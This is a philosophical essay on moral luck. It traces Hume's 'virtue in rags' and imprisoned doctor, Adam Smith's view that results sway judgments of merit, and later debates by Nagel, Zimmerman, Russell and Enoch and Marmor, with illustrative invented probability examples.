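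Chamberlain takes the passage on virtue in rags to mean that we approve of anyone who wants to help her friends or country, even if she cannot, because desires of that type usually do good. If so, the dungeon raises no difficulty about unused powers. The prisoner's longing to help the sick actually occurs in his mind, so his kindness is in use even by Hume's strict standard. Hume's wording allows this reading, since he says only that virtue in the dungeon can no longer "be exerted in action", not that it cannot be exerted at all.

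Other phrases suit a lasting trait better. Hume begins the passage with a person who has a certain *character*, and he later says that a change of fortune can make a benevolent *disposition* powerless. He also holds that a wish is weaker evidence of someone's character than an action is, so the character is presumably something more than the wish. Chamberlain can answer this objection because he takes "character" here to mean a trait. One wish would then be evidence of the longer series to which it belongs.

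The case is harder when fortune prevents the desires as well as the actions. Suppose that after ten years in his cell the doctor no longer thinks about sick people, because he never sees or hears of any. If a fellow prisoner fell ill, the doctor would feel compassion at once and would know what to do. On Chamberlain's reading, he has had no kind desires for years and we can approve only of those he used to have, whereas on Qu's reading he is still kind. His medical skill raises the same difficulty even without the ten years. On an ordinary day in prison, he may have no thought or feeling that could constitute his skill at setting bones, yet Hume certainly counts abilities among the qualities we esteem.

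Chamberlain's reading therefore fits the prisoner who longs to help, which is the case Hume's words most naturally suggest, and it is consistent with Hume's theory of power. Qu's richer notion of a disposition contradicts that theory but covers more of the people we would want to call virtuous in rags. A follower of Hume who is willing to give up the theory has a good reason to prefer Qu's notion, because we esteem kindness for what it usually does for people. An imprisoned doctor who would be moved by the first patient he met would do as much good after his release as one who had longed for patients all along.

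### One death and a thousand operations

A visitor can only infer a person's kindness, whether it is a lasting trait or a passing desire. So results may be part of our evidence about what someone's character is, even though Hume tells us to ignore accidental results when we judge that character.

How much we can learn from a result depends on how much more often it happens with one kind of character than with another. Suppose a surgeon is equally likely to be careful or careless. In this invented example, careful surgeons make a fatal error in 1% of their operations and careless surgeons in 2%, and for now we assume that no patient dies for any other reason.

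Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless surgeons each perform one operation, and on average one careful surgeon and two careless ones lose a patient. If we know only that one of these surgeons lost her patient, the probability that she is careless is 2/3, or about 67%. The other 197 patients survive, and careless surgeons operated on 98 of them. So if her patient lives, the probability that she is careless is 98/197, or about 49.7%.

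A family who decided after one death that the surgeon was careless would be wrong a third of the time. A family whose relative survived would have learned almost nothing about her. To combine many operations, we can use odds, meaning the probability that she is careless divided by the probability that she is careful. They start at 1. Each death multiplies them by 2, because careless surgeons lose patients twice as often, and each survival multiplies them by 98/99:

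> odds that she is careless = 2^(number of deaths) × (98/99)^(number of survivals)

It takes about 68 survivals to cancel the suspicion that one death creates. The table shows how the evidence builds up.

| The surgeon's record | Probability that she is careless |
|---|---|
| No operations | 50% |
| 1 operation, patient survives | 49.7% |
| 1 operation, patient dies | 67% |
| 100 operations, no deaths | 27% |
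| 1,000 operations, 10 deaths | 4% |
| 1,000 operations, 20 deaths | 98% |

Even after a hundred operations, we have a good deal of doubt about whether a surgeon is careful. About 13% of careless surgeons would have lost no patients by then, and about 63% of careful surgeons would have lost at least one. After a thousand operations, we can usually tell from her record which kind of surgeon she is.

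Real records are harder to interpret because patients also die of their illnesses. Suppose another 10% die whatever the surgeon does, and nobody can tell these deaths from the ones she causes. Careful surgeons then lose 11% of their patients and careless ones 12%, so a single death raises the probability that she is careless only from 50% to 52%. We would need roughly six times as many operations to learn as much about her as we would without these extra deaths.

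We could learn more by watching her work. Suppose that, before closing a wound, careful surgeons forget to count their instruments 5% of the time and careless ones forget 50% of the time. If we see her forget once, the probability that she is careless rises to 91%. If we see her count them, it falls to 34%, about as far as it would fall after 63 successful operations in a row. So Hume has good reason to treat actions as signs of what is in the mind. But we have to know which actions distinguish careful surgeons from careless ones, and somebody may have had to study many results to find that out.

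Using results as evidence of character is consistent with Hume's view that fortune should not affect how we judge it. Suppose we have watched the surgeon for years and are 99% sure that she is careful. If a patient now dies from her error, the probability that she is careless rises from 1% to about 2%. If we were completely certain that she was careful, the death would not change our opinion of her. A death should lower our opinion of her character only to the extent that it is evidence of what she is like, and we should not lower it further because the patient died.

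### Snails that keep coming back

Hume thought we could easily distinguish a peach tree's nature from accidental damage by snails. Simon Blackburn points out that a tree more prone to snails than others has a flaw, and that only repeated seasons can show it. A gardener therefore cannot tell after one bad summer whether the tree is weak or unlucky.

Suppose a sound tree loses its crop to snails one year in five and a vulnerable tree two years in five, and a gardener initially thinks his tree is equally likely to be either. After one ruined crop, the probability that his tree is vulnerable is 67%, as it was for the surgeon after one death. After three ruined crops in a row, it is 89%. He should also look at the rest of the orchard. If every tree lost its peaches in the same three years, there were a lot of snails, and he has learned little about his own tree.

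What looks like bad luck can also turn out to be a person's own fault. Hume describes people who fail in whatever business they take up because they have a "blundering understanding" or cannot stick to a decision. He thinks many would rather admit to the greatest crimes than be suspected of such defects, so a merchant like this has a strong motive to blame the weather or his partners. He may well be right after one failure, but if he fails ten times while his neighbours prosper in the same trade, the cause is probably his own defects.

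A generous man in rags is a victim of fortune if a single shipwreck took all his money. If he instead inherited three estates and lost each of them at cards, his poverty is partly his own doing. He may still be generous, but we can no longer treat his poverty as an accident that has nothing to do with his character.

### A tree with no seasons

A doctor locked in a cell will cure nobody, however long he stays there, whether he is good, cruel or incompetent. We learn nothing from his lack of cures, because it is equally likely in each case. If a visitor starts out thinking it 50% likely that he is a good doctor, and gets no other evidence, she should still think so after thirty years. It would be unfair to count those years against him, but they give her no reason to admire him.

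Hume avoids the problem by telling us what the prisoner is like, but in real life we have to find out. He says that the love a man's virtue wins "attends" him into the dungeon, which suggests that people loved him before he went in. They would have known him for years as their doctor, and his arrest doesn't make what they learned about him less reliable. Over time, though, it becomes weaker evidence of what he is like now, because prison may have changed him.

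A stranger would have to judge a prisoner by what the prisoner can still do, such as sharing his bread with another prisoner or showing concern for a sick gaoler. These acts relieve much less suffering than a doctor's practice does, but they could be better evidence of kindness. A hungry man who gives up half his loaf probably cares about the person who gets it, while a well-fed man may give away bread for many reasons. Silence can also reveal character. Chamberlain mentions Hume's example of Ajax in the *Odyssey*, whose refusal to speak expresses his noble disdain better than words could. Ajax is a ghost in the underworld, so he is even less able to act than the prisoner.

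A visitor can learn little about the prisoner's character by inferring his feelings from their causes. Hume's spectator can infer a patient's fear before an operation because almost everyone is afraid of surgery. But if the visitor knows only that the prisoner has heard about an epidemic in his town, she cannot infer that he is grieving for the sick, because whether the news would make him grieve depends on how kind he is, which is what she wants to know.

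Some dispositions may leave no evidence at all. If the soldiers arrested a man before he had treated his first patient and kept him alone ever since, nobody may learn whether he would have made a good doctor. He may not know either, just as Tim in his village does not know how he would treat people of another race. Hume's argument implies that such a man is as virtuous as the town doctor if he is in fact kind and skilful, but it gives us no reason to think that he is. Townspeople who accept the argument can therefore still send for the town doctor, because they have met his patients and are surer of what he is like.

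## Why did Adam Smith think results sway our judgment anyway?

If the townspeople knew the imprisoned doctor as well as they know the free one, and were certain that both were kind and skilful, Hume would expect them to praise the two men equally. His younger friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), agreed that luck ought not to affect such judgments but thought it nearly always does.

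Smith's discussion concerns merit, the quality of deserving reward, and demerit, the quality of deserving punishment. An action has merit if gratitude is a proper response to it, and demerit if resentment is. We judge whether a response is proper by asking whether an impartial spectator, an imagined bystander with nothing at stake, would share it. *Smith on Moral Sentiment and Moral Luck* (Russell, 1999) explains that our sense of merit therefore combines sharing the motive of the person who acted with sharing the gratitude of the person who benefited.

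### The equitable maxim

Smith divides an action into the intention or feeling behind it, the movement of the body, and the consequences. The movement cannot deserve blame, because a man pulls a trigger in the same way whether he shoots a bird or another man. The consequences deserve it even less, because they depend on fortune. We can hold someone responsible only for consequences that he intended, or that at least show something good or bad in his intention. Smith concludes that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention, a principle he calls an "equitable maxim".

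Smith claims that nobody disagrees with the maxim in general terms. If two people act from equally kind intentions, and one does great good while the other accidentally does none, everybody agrees that their actions have equal merit. But in particular cases, he says, our feelings hardly ever follow the maxim completely. He calls this an "irregularity of sentiment" and thinks everybody feels it but nobody is willing to admit it.

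### Anger at a stone

Smith traces this irregularity to the way gratitude and resentment work. Anything that gives us pleasure or pain immediately arouses these feelings, whether or not the effect was intended. We are angry for a moment at a stone that hurts us, and a child will hit it. If a sailor escaped a shipwreck on a plank and burned it for warmth as soon as he got ashore, his behaviour would seem unnatural to us, because we would expect him to keep the plank with some affection.

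A little reflection corrects our anger at the stone, because resentment is a desire to give pain back and a stone cannot feel any. An ox can feel pain, and people kill an ox that has gored someone to death, but this does not fully satisfy them. According to Smith, a resentful person mainly wants the offender to know that he is suffering for what he did, and to repent of it. So a person is a complete object of resentment only if he has caused pain, can feel pain himself, and caused it from an intention that we disapprove of. The same conditions hold for gratitude, with pleasure in place of pain and approval in place of disapproval.

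The good or harm that someone does is thus one cause of our feelings about him. If he means well and fails, that cause is missing, and he seems to deserve less gratitude than if he had succeeded. If he does great good or harm by accident, the cause is present without the intention, and he seems to have "a shadow of merit" or of demerit. The results of our actions depend on fortune, so fortune has some influence on what people feel they owe us.

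### When good and bad plans fail

Smith gives the example of two friends who each try to get someone a post, one failing and the other succeeding. People usually say they are equally obliged to both, but Smith thinks we should not take this quite literally. A generous person will feel almost the same towards both friends, yet even the best mind will feel slightly more for the one who succeeded. According to Smith, the impartial spectator feels this difference too.

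Smith then considers a general whom envious ministers prevent from winning a great victory. Everyone may agree that his plan was perfect, that carrying it out needed no more ability than devising it, and that he would certainly have succeeded. He still regrets the lost opportunity for the rest of his life, and not only for his country's sake. Smith says the general may deserve all the approval due to a great design, but lacks the merit of having performed a great action. An architect is similarly mortified if his plans are never carried out, though a good judge can see all his talent in the drawings. We may also believe that many men have more talent than Caesar had, without being as astonished by them.

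The general is more like Hume's prisoner than an unlucky surgeon is, because the ministers have stopped him from acting at all. Smith, like Hume, assumes that we know what the man could have done, so he can't be describing only a reasonable doubt about the general's ability.

Smith's evidence about failed crimes comes mostly from the law. He says that hardly any country punished a man with death for firing a pistol at his enemy and missing. A thief caught with his hand in a neighbour's pocket suffered only disgrace, but if he had had time to take a handkerchief, the law would have put him to death. Smith says the pistol-firer can't be excused on the ground that people plan many crimes they could never go through with, because he has already fired. He thinks this man's real demerit is the same whether he hits or misses, and that attempted murder should be a capital crime everywhere.

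Laws are imperfect evidence of how people feel, because there may be practical reasons for punishing failed crimes less. If a man will hang for a missed shot, he has less reason not to fire again. But Smith also describes how the offender feels. A man who was prevented by accident from committing a crime thanks Heaven for his escape for the rest of his life. He knows that his heart was as guilty as if he had done it, but he feels much less guilt, or none. Psychologists have since run experiments on how other people react to such cases.

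### When chance does harm

Luck can also add to our sense of merit or demerit. Smith gives the example of Tigranes, a king of Armenia who beheaded the first man to tell him that a formidable enemy was approaching. We think this barbarous, but we do not mind a king rewarding the messenger who brings news of a victory, though he has done nothing to deserve it. Smith explains that we accept almost any reason for a kind feeling but demand a very good one for a hostile feeling.

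We relax this demand when someone's carelessness has hurt another person. Smith distinguishes three degrees of negligence, and in each of them the same conduct meets a different response once it has done harm:

| Conduct | If no harm follows | If harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| A man throws a large stone over a wall into a street without warning anyone | He deserves some punishment | Many countries' laws allow his execution if he kills someone |
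| A man takes as much care of his neighbours as of himself, but less than he should | He deserves some blame, but no punishment | He must pay for the damage |
| A man lacks only the most anxious caution, as when he rides a horse that might take fright | He deserves no blame | The law often makes him pay for the damage |

Smith takes the rider from a Roman law about damage to property. A man's horse takes fright, he cannot control it, and it runs down his neighbour's slave. People then say he should never have ridden such a horse, though without the accident they would have thought him timid for refusing to ride it. An accident is some evidence that a man rides badly, but that does not explain the change in judgment here, because Smith supposes that the rider was no more careless than sensible people are every day.

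The rider runs to the injured man, apologises and wants to make amends. Smith asks why the rider should apologise more than any bystander, when he is just as innocent. Smith answers that even the impartial spectator makes some allowance for the victim's resentment, though it may be unjust.

### What the irregularity is for

Smith believed that God designed human nature for the happiness of the species, so he looked for benefits in this apparent weakness and found several.

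One benefit of being swayed by results is that it protects people from being punished on suspicion. If malicious feelings aroused our full resentment without any action, Smith argues, we would be as furious with a person we merely suspected of them as with a criminal. Every court would become "a real inquisition", and even the most careful conduct would not keep anyone safe, because others could still suspect bad wishes behind it. He concludes that we should punish only actions that do harm or attempt it, and leave feelings and designs to God, who can see them without error.

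Judging by results also makes people try harder. Smith thinks that human beings are made for action and must not be satisfied with wishing the world well, so we withhold our full applause, and even our full satisfaction with ourselves, until we have done some good. Suppose a man's conversation expresses the noblest feelings, but he has never done anything important. Even if he has only lacked an opportunity, we can still ask him what he has done. Smith thinks we can esteem and love him and still tell him "we owe you nothing". It would be extremely generous to reward him anyway, but we do him no wrong if we don't.

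Finally, the irregularity teaches people to fear harming others even by accident. Smith calls someone *piacular* if he has to atone for something he is not to blame for. In ancient religions, he says, a man who unknowingly walked on ground sacred to a god became piacular, and risked the god's vengeance until he had atoned. Similarly, a humane man who kills someone by accident, without any negligence, feels himself piacular "though not guilty". If the dead man's family is poor and he can afford it, he takes them under his protection. Smith's examples from the theatre include Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were.

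Smith calls the feeling a "fallacious sense of guilt", so he doesn't think the unlucky man has done wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams later called a similar feeling agent-regret. Williams feared that moral luck threatened the coherence of our moral concepts. Simon Blackburn argues against him in *Williams, Smith, and the Peculiarity of Piacularity* (2015), partly by comparing him with Smith.

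Smith ends by consoling people who have had bad luck. They can appeal to the equitable maxim and try to see themselves as they would have appeared if their plans had succeeded. The fairest and most humane of their neighbours will try to see them the same way.

### How far Smith disagrees with Hume

Hume and Smith agree on the considered verdict, but Hume thought it easy to separate character from fortune, whereas Smith says people need all their generosity and greatness of mind to do it.

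Hume and Smith differ partly in emphasis. Hume was speaking only of the general praise we give people, not of our feelings. Smith observes that people constantly *say* they are as grateful for a failed attempt as for a successful one. So Hume and Smith could agree that it is easy to correct what we say and hard to correct what we feel.

Hume and Smith disagree more about the standard by which we judge. Hume thinks we leave out the extra warmth we feel towards a lucky person when we take up the general point of view, whereas Smith thinks the impartial spectator shares some of it. Russell concludes that, on Smith's account, the irregularity belongs to the moral point of view itself. But Smith also says that the would-be murderer's real demerit is the same whether or not he hits his enemy, and that an action deserves as much punishment as the impartial spectator's resentment supports. If the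 spectator resents the successful murderer more, Smith seems to have two conflicting standards of demerit.

Hume's and Smith's theories of sympathy don't force them to disagree here. Sayre-McCord points out that, for Smith, sympathy arises more from a person's situation than from his actual feelings. We even sympathize with the dead, although we know they feel nothing. Smith also says that a benefactor has merit even if the person he helped isn't grateful, as long as we would be in that person's place. He could presumably have gone further, as Hume did, and let us imagine the patients the prisoner would have cured. But he thinks real benefits arouse our gratitude in a way that possible ones do not.

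Hume also never claims that it is useful to feel more for people who have had good luck, though he makes a similar argument about people close to us. In the note that follows his remarks on the peach tree, published eight years before Smith's book, he says that nature was wise to make us care most about our friends and relations, because our affections would otherwise be "dissipated and lost" for lack of a limited object.

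Hume and Smith disagree about the prisoner partly because they are asking different questions. Hume asks how virtuous the prisoner is, while Smith asks mainly what reward he has earned. A town can consistently esteem both doctors equally and pay only the one who treated its patients. But this doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the general loses some of his glory as well as his reward.

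### Is the irregularity useful?

Russell rejects Smith's claim that letting results sway our judgment does more good than harm. Giving less esteem to good attempts that fail discourages virtue, as Smith admits. Treating failed crimes leniently may let dangerous criminals escape the punishment they should receive. And if people can be resented and punished for accidents, they will live in fear of something they can't prevent. Smith accepts part of this criticism when he says that attempted murder should be a capital crime.

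Rosauro, in *Adam Smith: Justice and Moral Luck* (2025), points to a later passage in Smith's book that arguably reveals another drawback of letting results sway our judgment. Smith says that success keeps spectators from seeing the imprudence, and often the great injustice, of what ambitious men like Caesar do. He considers this useful too, since admiration for such men makes people easier to govern. A reader who thinks of the victims may instead see this effect as support for Russell's view.

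Russell also argues that we don't need the irregularity to make people take results seriously. We can refuse gratitude to someone who makes no sincere effort, and we can punish carelessness according to how serious it is, whether or not anyone is hurt. This seems right about the man who only wishes the world well. The equitable maxim already gives him little credit if he could have acted and didn't, because he can't have wanted to help very much. But it is harder to see what good we do by withholding applause from the general, who was trying as hard as he could.

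Carelessness is a more difficult case. Suppose that one careless throw in a hundred hits somebody, and that a town wants throwers to spend an average of one day in prison per throw. It could imprison a thrower for 100 days whenever he hits somebody and ignore all other throws. If watchmen saw every throw, it could instead give one day for each. But people rarely report a stone that hits nobody. If the town learns of every injury but only 2% of the harmless throws, it catches the thrower 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98% of the time. To keep the same average while punishing harmful and harmless throws alike, it would have to give everyone it caught about 34 days.

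These figures are invented, but they suggest that Russell's policy can encourage as much care as Smith's if people will accept 34 days in prison for a stone that did no damage. Smith thought nothing would shock our sense of fairness more than executing a man for a harmless throw, and people might also object to a month in prison. Russell could reply that this reaction is the irregularity we should be trying to correct.

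He answers the argument about the inquisition by saying that Smith drew the line in the wrong place. We can protect people's private thoughts by distinguishing desires a person merely has from desires he sets out to act on, without considering results. A court could then punish someone who shoots to kill and misses as severely as a murderer, without punishing anyone for their thoughts.

Smith draws nearly the same line when he says that people may punish actions that *attempt* harm. So the lighter punishment of failed attempts can't be what protects us from an inquisition. Russell notices the passage, but objects that Smith still assumes anyone who judged attempts by their intention would end up punishing bare intentions too. The wording of the maxim supports Russell, because it is about where the merit of an *action* lies and doesn't imply that a thought deserves the same treatment.

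A weaker version of Smith's argument survives this objection. A man who has firmly decided to shoot his enemy tomorrow may be as malicious as one who shoots today. If we resented people only for their malice, we would resent both equally, and a rule against punishing the first man might be hard to keep. Resentment that depends on visible harm, or on the fear of it, would make the rule easier to follow. Neither Smith nor Russell offers evidence on whether a society without such feelings would break the rule.

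### Can people grow out of it?

Russell also doubts that the irregularity is a fixed part of human nature. He observes that children learn not to be angry with stones, and that Smith ends by describing humane people who correct their feelings about the unlucky. If they can do it, others may too. Russell adds that if the irregularity is useful, these people are working against something that benefits everyone, yet Smith plainly admires them.

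Another piece of Russell's evidence is weaker. He takes Smith to say that barbarians punish people even when no injury has occurred, while civilised people are more lenient. But Smith writes that barbarians don't inquire much into the motives of an action that has had no consequences. He has just said that *all* nations punish failed crimes too lightly, and he seems to be explaining why civilised people do so because they are humane and barbarians because they have little interest in motives.

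If Smith means only that the irregularity is natural and hard to overcome, the humane people at the end don't refute him either. He says that they "endeavour" to see the unlucky man as they would have seen him if he had succeeded, and he has already said that a small difference remains in the best minds. Similarly, a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Russell's objection works against the stronger claim he attributes to Smith, that people can't correct these feelings at all.

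More recently, Rosauro has answered the charge that Smith would punish the innocent by arguing that his remarks on fortune make sense only together with his account of justice, which protects people's safety and happiness. When a careless act injures someone, it damages what justice protects, so the result matters in itself. Intention still affects how severe the punishment should be. The man who throws a stone into the street may lose his life because he shows contempt for other people, while the rider, who shows none, only has to pay for the damage.

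This makes Smith's view less harsh, since it can be fair to ask the rider, rather than his victim, to bear the cost of an accident. But it doesn't explain why a man who throws a stone should die if he kills someone and get off lightly if he doesn't. Smith says the man's folly and inhumanity are the same in both cases, and calls the death penalty here "excessively severe". The death gives the town a good reason to help the victim's family, and perhaps to make the man support them, but it doesn't show that he deserves to die.

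Finally, Russell points out a limit to the equitable maxim that matters for Hume's prisoner. Under the maxim, we should judge people by their intentions, even if they had no control over which intentions they formed. Luck in results therefore shouldn't affect our judgment, but luck in a person's circumstances and character still can. The town doctor resolves tonight to sit up with a dying patient. The prisoner has no patient, so he can't resolve to do the same, and a judge who looked only at what each man intended tonight might still give the doctor more credit. To call them equal, we have to judge them by the lasting disposition they share, as Hume did.

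## Can luck make a person more or less praiseworthy?

Russell points out that the equitable maxim doesn't remove luck in circumstances and character, which is a problem for anyone who wants to take luck out of moral judgment. In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper about this problem called "Moral Luck". Williams invented the phrase, and later wrote that he had expected it to sound like an oxymoron, since many people regard moral worth as the one thing that luck can't affect.

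### What we can control

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the problem begins with a principle that seems hard to deny. We can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors they control. It follows that we ought not to judge two people differently if they differ only in things beyond their control. If a woman steps on your toes, you will probably stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her. Similarly, if two drivers are equally careful and one kills a dog that runs in front of the car, we don't think that driver is a worse person than the other.

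Yet we often judge people for things that luck has partly decided. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, calls it moral luck when a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we still treat him in that respect as an object of moral judgment. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of luck | Example | In the case of the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant: how one's actions turn out | A drunk driver swerves onto the pavement, and there may or may not be someone there | The right treatment fails and the patient dies |
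| Circumstantial: the situations one faces | An officer in a concentration camp might have lived a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power | Soldiers lock one doctor in a dungeon |
| Constitutive: the character and abilities one has | An envious person can't help hating other people's success | One doctor has always had a kind temperament |
| Causal: the earlier events that determine one's choices | Events before a person's birth lead to the choice he makes today | A doctor's decision to study medicine had causes he never chose |

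Causal luck raises the old problem of free will, and most of the debate since Nagel has concerned the other three.

Nagel thinks it is too easy to conclude from the many counterexamples that the principle about control is false. When we notice a new way in which somebody lacked control, we feel that this matters too, and don't merely infer it from the principle. But if we keep subtracting whatever a person didn't control, we have to take away the results of his actions, then his circumstances, then his temperament, and finally the causes of his decisions. What remains to judge shrinks to "an extensionless point". Nagel believes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

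Nagel also suggests that in cases of negligence and failed attempts, we seem to measure blame by multiplying the person's fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose we give 1 unit of fault to a driver who forgot to have his brakes checked, 5 units to a drunk driver, and a seriousness of 100 to a death. If each of them kills a child, their blame comes to 100 and 500. But if a harmless outcome has a seriousness of 0, a drunk driver who hits nobody deserves no blame, which can't be right. Nagel himself says that the man with bad brakes would blame himself slightly even if nothing happened. So the danger must count for something by itself. If we measured praise the same way, Hume's prisoner would earn little or no praise, because he cures nobody however kind he is.

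### Hume's line between fortune and character

Hume discounts circumstantial luck when he says that virtue in rags is still virtue, and resultant luck when he says that snails don't make a peach tree any worse. Nagel disagrees about circumstantial luck, saying that someone who would have behaved heroically in a dangerous situation but never meets one has a different moral record from a hero. In a note he quotes Thomas Gray's poem about a country churchyard, where some "mute inglorious Milton" may lie. Hume could agree that the records differ, but he would still say that the character is the same.

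Hume does not discount luck in character itself. In *Of natural abilities*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he argues that natural abilities such as good sense, wit and genius are on the same footing as the qualities we usually call moral virtues, because they too are qualities of mind that please people who consider them and win love and esteem. He observes that some men fear passing for good-natured, in case people think them stupid. Our approval of abilities may feel different from our approval of kindness, but he points out that our approval also feels different from one moral virtue to another. In the Roman historian Sallust's portraits, for example, Caesar inspires love and Cato inspires esteem.

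Nobody chooses to have a quick mind, so Hume expects the objection that abilities deserve no credit because they are involuntary. He makes three replies:

1. Many accepted virtues are just as involuntary, including fortitude and greatness of mind. It is almost impossible for anyone to change his character in any important respect. The more violent a man's temper is, the less he can help it, and the more vicious we think him.
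2. Nobody has explained why virtue and vice must be voluntary when beauty and ugliness are not. For Hume, moral distinctions come from pleasure and pain, and a quality can please us whether or not its possessor chose it.
3. Free will has no place in our actions any more than in our qualities. Our actions are more voluntary than our judgments, but this doesn't make them more free.

The third reply depends on Hume's general theory of the will, but the others don't. Hume also explains why moralists stressed the difference between abilities and virtues. Praise, blame, reward and punishment can change how honestly people behave, but they do little to make a foolish person wiser. Lawmakers and clergymen therefore concentrated on the conduct they could influence. Hume thinks people in ordinary life have no such purpose and simply praise whatever pleases them.

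A critic may object that Hume draws his line in an arbitrary place. Suppose the man in the cell next to the doctor's is cold and indifferent, but would have been kind if gentler people had brought him up. Neither prisoner controlled what happened to him, yet Hume disregards the soldiers who kept the doctor from his patients and not the parents who kept this man from becoming kind. If bad luck doesn't reduce the doctor's merit, it seems unfair that it should reduce his neighbour's so much.

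Hume can reply that his reason for ignoring the dungeon was that it isn't part of the doctor's character, not that the doctor couldn't control it. The neighbour's coldness is part of his character, however he came to have it. Similarly, a gardener who prefers one peach tree to another doesn't ask whether the better tree deserved its good roots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of character differ from judgments of responsibility, and that the principle about control may apply to some kinds of moral assessment but not others. Someone who praises character as Hume does can therefore accept luck in character without contradicting himself.

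Nagel would probably answer that this reply leaves out what is distinctive about moral judgment. In his view, to blame a person is to judge *him*, not merely to note that it is bad that he exists or has certain qualities. Condemning someone implies that he should not be like that, "not that it is unfortunate that" he is. Hume's comparison of vice with ugliness seems to lose this distinction. Kant kept it by holding that morality demands virtue of everyone, so virtue must be possible for everyone, and no one's temperament can count for or against him. But Nagel finds Kant's conclusion unacceptable too, because we still think worse of an envious man for his envy even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and never does anything to spoil their success.

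That example favours Hume, because it is hard to explain our low opinion of the envious man by anything he controls. But it doesn't show that he *deserves* that opinion in the way a thief deserves punishment. Hume's way of praising and blaming doesn't require this kind of desert, so a reader who thinks it is essential to morality will find his account of virtue incomplete.

### What a person would have done

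Anyone who discounts the dungeon because the prisoner couldn't control it must also discount much else. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman took this reasoning to its conclusion in 2002. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he separates the scope of a person's responsibility (how many things he is responsible for) from its degree (how praiseworthy or blameworthy he is). If two people try to commit the same murder and only one succeeds, only that one is responsible for a death, but on Zimmerman's view both are equally to blame.

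Zimmerman then considers a man who doesn't try to kill anyone. George shoots Henry, who has insulted him. Georg doesn't shoot Henrik, perhaps because he is too timid or thick-skinned, or because he is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as responsible as George if Georg would freely have shot Henrik but for some such feature that he couldn't control. The scope of Georg's responsibility is zero, since there is nothing he is responsible for, but he is still to blame because of what he would have done.

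By this reasoning the imprisoned doctor should get full credit for the patients he would have treated. So should the cold man in the next cell, if he would have treated them just as devotedly with a warmer temperament. Hume would praise only the doctor. He could also treat the explanations of Georg's restraint differently. Deafness keeps Georg from hearing an insult much as a wall keeps the doctor from his patients, and we learn nothing about his motives from it. But timidity and a thick skin are part of Georg's character. A man whom insults hardly bother is milder than George, and for Hume this is a real difference, though neither man chose his temperament.

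Zimmerman admits that if some feature of Georg is essential to who he is, nobody can say what Georg himself would have done without it. He denies that timidity is such a feature, but concedes that we may not be able to remove luck from responsibility entirely.

Critics also doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would freely have done. Perhaps a bolder Georg might have shot Henrik or might have walked away, and nothing settles which. This is a bigger problem for Zimmerman than for Hume. Zimmerman needs it to be true that Georg would have fired. Hume can esteem the imprisoned doctor because kindness like his usually relieves people, without settling whether he would have got up for a particular patient on a particular night.

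Nathan Hanna objects to Zimmerman with the example of Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, isolated utopia. She has never developed the traits that would lead her to resist tyranny, and would collaborate in conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna thinks she is less culpable than someone who really collaborated. Many readers will agree, and this is a problem for Hume too. Suppose a German collaborator had exactly Jenny's character. If we judge them both by the usual tendency of their compliance, which may do little harm in most societies, we seem to judge the collaborator too leniently. If we say that his conduct revealed something worse, such as a readiness to sacrifice others for his own safety, then Jenny has that quality too, and we must think as badly of her. Either way, their characters are equally good or bad. Hume could add that years of collaboration would probably have made the German's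 character worse, but it would still have been the same as Jenny's when he first collaborated.

If we esteem a good man who never had the chance to help anyone, to be consistent we must also think less of comfortable people who would behave badly but have never been in a situation that showed it, and some of us may be among them.

### Can we deny moral luck?

The law professors Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), accept the principle about control and argue that the usual examples don't refute it. In their main example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk from a party and run a red light. Arnold gets home safely, but Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. The question is whether Brian is more to blame than Arnold.

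Enoch and Marmor agree that Brian killed someone and Arnold didn't, and that Brian's act was worse in one sense, but only in the way that an earthquake is worse when it kills more people. This doesn't settle how much blame he deserves, because we hold people responsible for their actions only under some descriptions of them. Suppose the pedestrian was about to discover a cure for AIDS. Brian then prevented millions of people from getting it, but few of us would hold him morally responsible for that. Enoch and Marmor argue that responsibility depends on which consequences a driver could have foreseen. Arnold and Brian both knew that drunk drivers kill people, and took the same risk. If Cynthia drives as carefully as possible and hits and kills someone who steps out unexpectedly, she isn't morally responsible for the death at all.

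They explain away the feeling that Brian is worse by distinguishing blameworthiness from reactions related to blame, such as punishment, public condemnation and remorse. Whether Brian is blameworthy depends on what is true of him. Whether to punish him is a practical question that may depend on deterrence, cost, and what others need to see condemned. It also depends on evidence, because we rarely know exactly how reckless a driver was, and an accident is some sign that he was more reckless than most. So we could have good reason to treat Brian more harshly than Arnold even if they are equally to blame. Similarly, an investor who loses money on a sound decision has done nothing foolish, but that doesn't entitle her to a refund.

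Enoch and Marmor treat luck in circumstances in much the same way, and one of their examples is close to Hume's prisoner. Debbie and Edward are equally brave and generous. On her morning walk on the beach, Debbie sees a child drowning and risks her life to save him. Edward never gets such a chance. Even if we were sure he would have done the same, we would have reason to celebrate only Debbie, because we want a story to tell children about someone they can admire and imitate. It doesn't follow that she is more praiseworthy. If Edward complained, his resentment would be understandable but childish. A parent might reassure a small boy that he would have been just as good as his sister, but an adult should know this without being told.

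Enoch and Marmor add that we can rarely be as sure of what someone would have done as of what he did. In their example, White is determined to kill Orange, but arrives to find that Green has already done it. White could tell Green that he may be just as bad as Green, "but we will never know for sure". Enoch and Marmor also observe that we condemn people more the closer they came to acting. We think worse of White than of an ordinary person who might have collaborated with the Nazis in other circumstances. This would be puzzling if we judged people only for what they did, but it makes sense if we judge them for what they would have done and treat closeness as evidence of that. Another possible explanation is that a person who gets closer to a crime has usually formed more bad intentions and taken more preparatory steps, but they think this doesn't fit every case.

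Their best argument is that the principle about control is so plausible that we should keep it unless someone produces two people who differ only by luck and clearly differ in how blameworthy they are. It isn't enough that one did more damage, or that we have reason to treat one more harshly. They think the defenders of moral luck haven't offered such a pair.

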